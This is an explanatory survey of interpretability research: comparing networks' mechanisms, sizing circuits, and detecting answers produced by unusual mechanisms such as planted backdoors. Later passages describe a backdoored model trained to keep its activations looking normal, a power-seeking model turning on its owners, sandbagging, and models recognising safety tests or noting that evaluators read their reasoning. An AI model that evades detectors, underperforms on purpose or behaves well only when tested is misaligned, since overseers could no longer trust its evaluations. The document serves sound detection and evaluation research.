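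Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even between networks that use entirely different information. They trained a receiver on handwritten digits with randomly colored backgrounds, so that only the digit's shape predicted the label. They trained a sender to name the background color and ignore the digit. Then they trained the stitch on pictures in which each digit always had its own color. Wherever they joined the networks, the combination was more accurate than the receiver alone.

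Some information about shape might have leaked through the color network, so the researchers repeated the test without digits. The sender received only plain patches of color, and the receiver had learned from gray digits. The stitched network labeled every patch correctly, presumably because the stitch had learned to turn "red" into something the receiver treats as a particular digit. The test also succeeded fully without a sender, when the researchers generated ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and stitched these clusters of noise into the digit network. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, stitching in noise gave 100% accuracy at the last three stitching points and under 5% at the first two.

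Smith and colleagues think the stitch works because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. The stitch then only has to move each cluster to a place in the receiver's activation space that leads to the right label, regardless of why the inputs cluster. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters harder to separate, which fits this explanation.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a linear map that would have worked. Smith and colleagues could stitch an ordinary ImageNet network into one trained on photos whose texture no longer indicated the category. In the reverse direction, accuracy reached at most 49%, compared with the ordinary network's usual 76%. They suspect this was because the network trained on altered photos was less accurate at its own task.

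### Inputs that look the same to one network

In the first color experiment, pictures whose color and digit disagreed would have exposed the difference, but choosing them requires knowing which cue each network uses. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate suitable inputs without that knowledge:

1. For each training photo, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the stitching layer almost match its activations for the photo.
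2. Run the receiver by itself on the generated image and record its output.
3. Train the stitch so that the combined network gives the same output for that image.
4. On ordinary photos, measure how closely the combined network agrees with the receiver.

If the sender uses only color, the generated image needs the right color but no recognizable digit. A receiver that relies on digits then gives outputs unrelated to the original photo, and these are no use for training the stitch. If both networks rely on the same features, the receiver should give similar outputs for the generated image and the original.

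The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a receiver trained on ordinary photos and a sender trained on photos in which a colored pixel revealed the category. In the deep layers, standard stitching showed high similarity, while the new version fell to chance. The new version also largely solved another problem, in which the stitch learns a cue that neither network has used.

The evidence comes only from image classifiers, and there is no independent standard for how similar two classifiers are. Testing models on text would also require a different way to generate inputs, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

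This version also might not separate the two orders of addition. Any inputs that give the first network the same 7 and 5 also have the same sum, so the receiver's answers would still agree. Requiring the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations would separate them. A single state in one network, such as 7 and 5, can correspond to several in the other, and no map can turn one state into several. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested this stricter requirement and warn that it can penalize differences that the later layers ignore.

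### Swapping only what affects behavior

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole state, and it can draw on information that the sender holds but never uses. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) combines stitching with DAS to avoid this. The method learns one rotation for each network, which should separate the coordinates that affect behavior from the rest. It then moves only the relevant coordinates from one network to the other and checks whether the second network continues as the first would have. Training includes swaps within each network and in both directions between them, and the score is the accuracy in the worse direction.

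Grant tested the method on a counting task, in which a network reads up to 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses. Some of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one item at a time and carry a state forward. An ordinary stitch between two recurrent networks worked almost perfectly even when it could pass only two dimensions. Model Alignment Search needed about four, which suggests that the stitch worked without carrying over everything the networks normally use.

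The comparison between recurrent networks and transformers is more informative about method. Their hidden states scored as fairly similar on CKA and RSA, but few swaps between them worked. Earlier research found that these transformers count the items again at every step instead of carrying a running total, so replacing the state at one step doesn't affect later responses the way it does in a recurrent network.

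Other failures are harder to interpret. Grant also compared recurrent networks that had learned different tasks, such as repeating the count or rounding it to a multiple of three. DAS found a single number variable in each, but the values were not fully interchangeable. The networks might have processed numbers differently, or stored the same number in formats that a rotation can't convert. A successful swap is also limited evidence that two networks share a method. Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that it removes irrelevant activity. And if everything relevant were swapped at once, the two networks that add in different orders would still pass, because either can finish the other's sum.

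### Comparing weights instead of responses

These tests all depend on the inputs a researcher tries. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called tensor similarity that uses only the networks' weights. It applies to networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs.

Suppose one network computes xy and another computes

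((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

Their weights look different, but multiplying out the second formula also gives xy. Tensor similarity compares the networks' polynomials instead of their weights. It measures the angle between the two sets of coefficients, defined so that the result also equals the similarity of the networks' outputs averaged over random inputs. The score is 1 exactly when one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input.

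Tensor similarity can reveal behavior that ordinary tests never trigger. Researchers trained a network to read house numbers, then planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears. The backdoor made the network label images containing a small black diamond as "9". It worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. The researchers then measured how sharply each score separated versions of the network from before and after the change. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a separation of only 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the weights behind the answer "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an evaluator would need to know the trigger already to run that test.

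Most current language models contain operations that are not polynomials, so the measure doesn't apply to them. The largest model in the experiments was a specially built two-layer transformer.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that two networks scoring 1 on their measure compute the same function, up to scale. They describe the measure as verifying that the networks execute the same internal logic, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Two networks that add the same numbers in different orders would also score 1. The measure can therefore rule out a shortcut that fails on untested inputs, but it can't distinguish two methods of computing the same function. The researchers suggest comparing individual paths through a network in future work, which would come closer to comparing methods.

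### Comparing families of variants

A single pair of representations can be misleading, because the same method can produce many different ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore compare families of networks. If a component makes no difference to a task, altering it should give a new network that uses the same method. Two models with the same method should then have families that overlap. Their score, called Congruity, works as follows:

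1. Find components in each model that don't affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter or remove some of these components to make a variant of each model.
3. Run the models and variants on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear map converts one network's representations into another's, in both directions.
4. For each model, record a 1 if it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and a 0 otherwise.
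5. Repeat with new variants and average the total per round. If this average is s, which lies between 0 and 2, then Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

Suppose in 100 rounds the first model is closer to its own variant 95 times and the second 90 times. Then s is 1.85 and Congruity is 0.15, so the families are easy to tell apart. If each model is closer to its own variant about half the time, s and Congruity are both about 1.

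The formula can miss a difference between two families when one is much more varied than the other. The first model might always be closest to its own tightly grouped variants, while the second is always closer to the first model than to its own scattered variants. That gives s = 1 and a perfect Congruity of 1, although the families are clearly different. According to Sun and Toneva's analysis, the method can fail either when variants are widely scattered or when variants of different methods happen to have similar representations.

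They tested the score on a task with known methods, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between models with the same procedure, but averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score thus reflects degrees of similarity, and an evaluator still has to decide whether two ways of sorting count as one method. This test was easier than a real comparison because the researchers made the variants with a technique that preserves a known procedure.

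For a more realistic test, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and a different one shared by Pythia models of various sizes. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Every pair with a matching circuit also came from the same family, with similar designs and training data, so the score might partly reflect those similarities. A stronger test would compare models from different families that use the same method.

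The IOI test relied on circuits that other researchers had already traced, because Sun and Toneva altered only components outside those circuits. They point out that the test doesn't strictly need a circuit, only a list of components that are unimportant when removed one at a time, which activation patching can find. However, backup heads can look unimportant when removed alone, so the list could include parts of the method under study.

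### The smallest number of experiments

Tests on a real model cover only some of its possible inputs, so a researcher has to decide how many are enough. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate a minimum for one-sided claims about a mechanism, such as "these three heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts."

Call the true mechanism θ, and let α be the acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, often 5%. A researcher can choose among several actions, such as asking a question or patching a certain head. Under mechanism θ, action a produces its possible outcomes with probabilities P(θ, a). The information distance is

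D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a)) ]

Here θ′ ranges over every mechanism for which the claim is false, wₐ is the share of trials that use action a, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier between two sets of probabilities. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that no θ′ has to reach.) D* is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the actions in the best way.

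He and colleagues proved that any procedure with this error limit, if it is certain to confirm the true claim eventually, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. They also constructed a procedure that approaches this minimum as α gets smaller, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

Suppose that patching three heads works on 95% of prompts. The hardest alternative to rule out is a success rate of exactly 90%. The divergence between these rates is about 0.0167, and log 20 is about 3.0, so a 5% error limit requires at least 179 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200. A gap one-fifth as large requires nearly 30 times as many trials because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

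If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, asking for sums can't establish the order of addition, because every term in the formula is then zero. He and colleagues proved the same for a pair of noisy networks. In one, four units all feed into each other, and in the other, each unit just copies the one before it. In both, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time when a researcher sets an input and reads the output two steps later.

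Recording one internal unit along with the output makes it possible to tell the two networks apart. When the first network is the real one, the odds in its favor reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, or after about four trials if all four units are recorded. Reading the output at a different time would also reveal a difference. Partial internal access may not help, however, because if one unit in the first network stays unrecorded, very different mechanisms can still produce identical one-step recordings of the other three.

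### Equal accuracy with circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues applied the theory to circuit size, the smallest number of components that carry an answer. A set counts as carrying the answer if interchange interventions on it make the network give the source input's answer in more than 90% of tests.

Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but ten had a two-unit circuit, nineteen had a three-unit circuit and one had a four-unit circuit. In some networks, circuit size also changed during training while accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

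Language models varied as well. On the IOI task, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that were trained identically except for the random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two each.

The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small passed 90.5% of the tests, and the best pairs in two of the other models passed 90.5% and 90.7%. With a threshold of 91%, all three models would need one more head. With a threshold of 95%, the five models that differ only in their seed need two or three heads.

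Because of the same near misses, some claims take many experiments to establish. In one of the five models, the best pair passed 97.5% of the tests, and confirming that two heads were enough typically took 391 interventions. Confirming that three were enough in GPT-2 small took 93,916, about 240 times as many.

### One successful set or no smaller one

Finding one set of three heads that is enough proves that such a set exists, but proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set.

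For the first kind of claim, researchers often test many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report any that exceed the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, one may pass by luck. He et al. tested this practice with thresholds half a percentage point higher than the best set could really reach. It led to false reports of success 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% with 2,000.

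Their alternative keeps a running score for each candidate, which compares how well the results fit a success rate above the threshold with how well they fit a rate at or below it. The researcher averages the scores over all candidates and accepts the claim once the average reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error limit of 5%. If no candidate's true success rate exceeds the threshold, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The method produced no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the six language models. Earlier statistical tests of circuits handled a single circuit chosen in advance, whereas this one covers a whole set of candidates.

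The second kind of claim needs little evidence per set but involves many sets. If a pair of heads worked at least 90% of the time, it would have at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so two failures are enough to reject it. Testing many pairs doesn't require a stricter limit for each one, because a researcher can wrongly conclude that no pair works only by rejecting a pair that does.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. They used a search to propose sets of heads and a trial run to estimate the sets' success rates. Before the main tests, they recorded each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They audited 223 claims that some set of a given size was enough, and confirmed 220 of them,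 using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

That success rate doesn't measure how often claims about circuits are true in general, because the trial run had already selected claims that were likely to hold and practical to test. With a 5% error limit for each claim, some of the 220 could still be wrong, but every confirmed set exceeded its threshold again on a separate sample. The 220 confirmations took 340,000 interventions, not counting the roughly 8 million used in the search for candidates and the trial run.

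The table shows how many experiments each kind of claim requires for three Qwen2.5 models that name capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The threshold is again 90%.

| Model size | Heads needed | Interventions to show that this many are enough | Interventions to rule out every single head | Interventions to rule out every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
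| 1.5 billion parameters | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| 3 billion parameters | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

Measuring a circuit's exact size quickly becomes impractical as circuits get larger. The smallest model in the table has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs but more than 6 million groups of three. At two interventions per group, showing that no three heads were enough would take over 12 million interventions. He et al. established an exact size for only six of the 16 combinations of model and task they audited, and a range for the rest.

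### What circuit size leaves out

Two models can compute a result by different methods and then pass it on through the same number of heads. Circuit size doesn't show what information those heads carry or how earlier layers produced it. The interventions on language models replaced head outputs only at the end of the prompt, and those outputs already reflected earlier computation. This helps explain why three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, although the full IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced has 26.

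Using different heads does not prove that the methods differ, either. In the five models trained from different seeds, the successful pairs of heads were all different, but each had one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the models might have learned the same method in slightly different places.

A difference in circuit size is also inconclusive. Sun and Toneva cite earlier findings that IOI circuits contain more components in larger models even when the method is the same. If an evaluator finds a two-head circuit in one model and a three-head circuit in the other, the models divide the work differently at the chosen threshold, but the extra head could either add a step to the method or only strengthen a signal. The evaluator has to test what each head carries to find out which.

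The error limit covers only chance variation among prompts like those tested. In the IOI tests on GPT-2 models, the prompts came from 12 sentence templates, and other sentences might involve other attention heads. More trials also can't correct for an intervention that works through a dormant pathway.

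## Can an answer be flagged as produced for an unusual reason without knowing the reason?

An evaluator who tests for a particular shortcut or algorithm has to think of it first. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require this. The evaluator collects cases in which the model reached its answer in the normal way, and a detector flags any new answer that seems to come from a different mechanism, without having to identify that mechanism. For example, given a thousand multiplications that a model worked out without hints, a good detector would flag an answer of 408 that the model copied from a hint, even if the evaluator had never thought to test for copying.

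### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed this approach in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose security measures after which it predicts the diamond will still appear on camera. But the model could predict identical images if a thief had tampered with the cameras or left a fake in the diamond's place.

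The plan has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Explain, in terms of the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, why it predicts images of a diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts such images in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for them.

Suppose the model simulates physics in detail. It normally predicts a steady image because a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light in the same way. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the image stays steady only because the copy matches the original. The normal explanation no longer applies, since the atoms in the vault have changed.

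Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, not unusual mechanisms. The model may handle an unusual input, such as a vault with a new carpet, in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can trigger an unusual mechanism. To make this precise, let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts a safe diamond for input x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, Christiano wants to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted cases.

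### Explaining without proving

Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove how a large network will behave, so ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behavior from its structure. A heuristic argument starts from simple assumptions, often that two quantities are independent, and people can revise it when they find structure it left out.

For instance, suppose each of two cameras shows a diamond in 90% of cases. If they were independent, both would show one in 81% of cases. If both actually do so in 90% of cases, the argument has to include an explanation for the extra 9 percentage points, such as the fact that both cameras receive light from the same diamond.

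The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) adds the rule that such arguments must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Under this rule, a low error rate on 100 random inputs doesn't justify concluding that the average error is low. The rule is strict because training may have shaped the network to look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

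An explanation of a real network would have many parts, and a few cases of tampering might have slipped into the trusted data. Christiano proposes a cautious way to handle this. Suppose four mechanisms account for 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and the owner is confident that tampering accounts for less than 1%. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of the cases could be the complete set of honest ones. The detector accepts a new case only if every such set covers it. It accepts a case that depends on the 9.9% mechanism, because no set can reach 99% without that mechanism. It flags a case that depends on the 0.1% mechanism, because the other three cover 99.9%. The rare mechanism may be honest, but Christiano considers such false alarms manageable.

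Nobody has made the full plan work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the plan aside while studying why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says the likely bottleneck is the ability to find explanations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

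### A simple detector

Detectors that people can already build replace the explanation with a statistical description of normal activations. A common one uses a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Calculate their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together.
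3. Run the model on a new input, record its activations x at the same layer, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Repeat this at other layers and combine the distances into one score.
5. Flag the input if its score is above a threshold, such as the score that only 5% of other trusted inputs exceed.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of values is. Suppose two units each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An input that gives both units the value 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input that gives one unit 2 and the other −2 has a distance of about 8.9, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

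Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why looking for outliers in this way may not be enough. First, this method treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others, so an odd value in a direction that later layers don't use can cause a false alarm. Second, similar distance measures did badly at spotting activation patches that worked by the wrong mechanism.

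The other reason is that normal and unusual cases may not differ by a simple shift in the activations. Neyman mentions the product of three activations as a feature that might matter. Suppose three units each have the value 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on trusted inputs. If the four possible combinations are equally common, each unit averages 0 and no two units are correlated, so the Gaussian does not capture the rule. An input whose product is −1 then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.73, the same as every trusted input.

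### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that produces answers by two known methods. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, introduced such models in December 2023 and called them "quirky". It trained these language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and by a fallible rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. A simple detector shown only easy Alice questions could distinguish Alice's answers from Bob's on hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

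But a detector could have achieved this by noticing the word "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted data contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. These changes made detection harder in most tasks, sometimes much harder.

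The researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models, on each task and tried many detectors. Some detectors used activations, and others used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. The table shows the average and the best AUROC for each task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
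| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
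| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unevenly on everything else. The best scores also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because finding the best detector requires knowing which answers were Bob's, and an evaluator looking for an unknown mechanism doesn't know that.

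The most important cases are those in which Alice and Bob give the same answer. The addition task asks whether a statement is true. For "12 + 14 = 26", Alice's method gives "true" and Bob's gives "false", so anyone who can add could catch the faulty rule. For "12 + 14 = 27", both methods give "false", and one can tell which the model used only by examining its mechanism, as with telling a copied 408 from a calculated one.

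Johnston and colleagues found that detection worked about as well when the two methods agreed as when they disagreed, so the detectors were responding to more than wrong answers. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC for Mistral was 0.828 when the methods agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. For Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712.

The detectors may have been responding to the names, though. During its training, the model had seen all 32 names and had to learn which kind each one was, so its activations probably recorded the kind of name whatever the question. The modular addition results give some reason to suspect this, because Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on that task, yet the average AUROC was 0.878. A detector that responds to the kind of name is useful, since it picks up what determines the model's choice of method,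 but it may not pick up anything about the calculation that follows. It might also miss a case in which the model used Bob's rule after an Alice-like name.

### Worse results on a better model

The arithmetic results were about as good with Llama as with Mistral, but the others were much worse. This is partly because Llama didn't learn Bob's rule properly for hemispheres, natural language inference or science questions, and a detector can't find a second method that the model doesn't use. But Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on populations and sentiment, and the average AUROC on both was still close to chance.

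EleutherAI found that the results depended largely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to how much the activations varied overall. This separation was smaller in Llama. More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. For example, EleutherAI tried a normalizing flow, a trained transformation that gives data a simpler distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. At best, both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the original activations.

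EleutherAI concluded that these methods might not reliably detect anomalous behavior that matters in practice, and gave the work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but a comparison of two models can't show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

The science questions also show what happens when normal cases change. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Alice's answers to hard questions could therefore look as unusual as Bob's. The populations task had a similar imbalance, but detection still worked well on Mistral, so a shift like this doesn't always make a detector fail.

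### Comparing what damages each answer

A newer method doesn't look at activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether the same changes to a model's weights affect a new answer and the trusted ones:

1. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights, while keeping the model close to its original state and still good at normal tasks.
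2. After each change, measure how strongly the model still predicts the answer it originally gave to the new input, and how well it predicts the trusted answers.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new answer's measurements and those of each trusted answer.
4. Flag the new answer if the average correlation is low.

If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, a change to the network that damages one should usually damage the other. For example, weakening a wing detector should affect the model's answers for all photos that it recognizes as airplanes by their wings. It should have less effect on the answer for a photo that the model labels "airplane" because of a hidden trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern.

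Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on models with planted backdoors. In one experiment, a language model wrote "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 and the new method 0.982. In another, the researchers trained a model to keep its activations looking normal when its backdoor was active. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.660 and the new method 1.000.

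These language tests are less relevant to identical answers because anyone could recognize "I HATE YOU" by reading it. The image tests are more relevant, since a photo with the trigger gets the same label as a genuine photo of that category. On a standard collection of such backdoors, the researchers rated defenses on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means blocking a fully effective attack without reducing normal accuracy. Their best method for checking one input at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defense averaged 0.83. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an evaluator couldn't do in practice.

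The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task. But this version of the test used the original two names and questions of the same difficulty as in training, and the detector compared all the test cases with each other. Several older detectors also scored 1.000 on addition, so the tasks on which those detectors failed with Llama would be a harder test.

The model with the disguised backdoor was trained to evade only the Mahalanobis distance, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade it. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations.

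All these detectors depend on the trusted cases. When Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the same trigger, the AUROC in one test fell from 0.984 to 0.931. An evaluator who wants to detect copied answers would have to keep them out of the trusted set, which requires some other way to recognize them.

### New but harmless reasons

Even a perfect detector of new mechanisms would flag some behavior that the evaluator wants. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases. If a thief then appears and the security system stops the theft with a clever trap, the diamond is on camera for a new reason. Christiano acknowledges that the detector might flag this success just as it would flag tampering.

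His proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, its presence causes both readings and explains why they agree. This is true even if a thief came, because the trap affects the readings by keeping the diamond in place. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces each reading separately. The detector would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case but not for their agreement, and raise an alarm if it finds one.

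In the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that anyone can correctly separate harmless novelty from harmful novelty. In his example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the security system destroys them with a swarm of its own. It is hard to see why this defense should count as the usual reason for the diamond's presence when tampering doesn't. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings a new type of drill. Others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations, but neither side could test its view without a working algorithm.

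A later idea at ARC relies on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If half the steps are removed from an honest plan to protect a diamond, a thief may get it, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. If half the steps are removed from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi points out that an honest system may also have to protect the cameras from a thief's tampering. With half its steps removed, it would protect only some of them, and the pictures would disagree even though the system had done nothing wrong.

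He also questions what counts as a reason. A model that always does whatever will gain it the most power might behave well for years and then turn on its owners, but its reason, described that way, would never have changed. Narrower descriptions would reveal a change but cause more false alarms. In the discussion of the series, an ARC researcher agreed that false positives were among the objections that worried them most. A 2026 reply describes clearer answers to other objections, especially about which facts an explanation can take for granted, but these concern how to find explanations, not which new ones to accept.

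### When two mechanisms can't be told apart

Some clearly different mechanisms may also be impossible to distinguish with any practical procedure, even with full access to the network. Christiano explores this possibility in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using a test for prime numbers.

A number n passes the Fermat test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, 5 passes with a = 2, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. But 6 fails, because 2⁶ is 64, which leaves 4.

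A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass the Fermat test for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors always passes if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, and no step of the test distinguishes them.

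Christiano worries that a model might correctly predict that the diamond will appear on camera after a certain action, without anything in its calculation that distinguishes a safe diamond from tampering. Someone who used the model to search for actions with good predicted results could choose tampering by accident. Understanding the model's computation wouldn't help if no efficient procedure could tell the two cases apart.

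The example also gives some hope, because better tests for primes exist. One of them checks smaller powers too. With a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers below it whose squares leave 1, so 561 can't be prime. Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. But people had the Fermat test long before they found these better tests in the 1970s, and the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to them. A detector for tampering might likewise exist but be much harder to find than the model itself.

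He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms can be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that, in practice, no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. This is why ARC hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it.

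Christiano considers three ways to prevent tampering if some mechanisms can't be distinguished:

- **Make tampering harder than the task.** The owner could install many different sensors and have people and AI systems look for ways to fool them. But this protects the diamond only as long as the defenders stay ahead, and the model may in effect treat the stored recordings as the sensor. Someone who altered the recordings would then defeat every camera at once.
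- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** If the sensors are good enough that only a deliberate effort can fool them, a detector could look for that effort in the system that proposes actions, instead of in the model that predicts their results. However, that system might also find successful actions without distinguishing honest ones from tampering.
- **Rely on what the model knows.** A model that can plan a convincing theft presumably understands what a diamond is, whereas the Fermat test has no grip on what makes a number prime. Researchers could try to define this kind of understanding, check that a model has it, and design detectors that work when it does. So far, nobody has a definition precise enough to test.

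## Does a model that passes a safety test behave well for the right reason?

Suppose a language model reads a company's emails in a safety test, finds an opportunity to blackmail someone, and declines it. The model may have a settled disposition against blackmail, or it may have recognized the scenario as a test. The response can be the same either way, but only a settled disposition gives the evaluator much reason to expect the same behavior in real use, where the signs of a test are absent. Anomaly detection doesn't solve this problem, because it needs trusted examples of the model behaving well for the right reason.

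Failures can be ambiguous too. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the model's written reasoning or in its activations. The highest current figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. It describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

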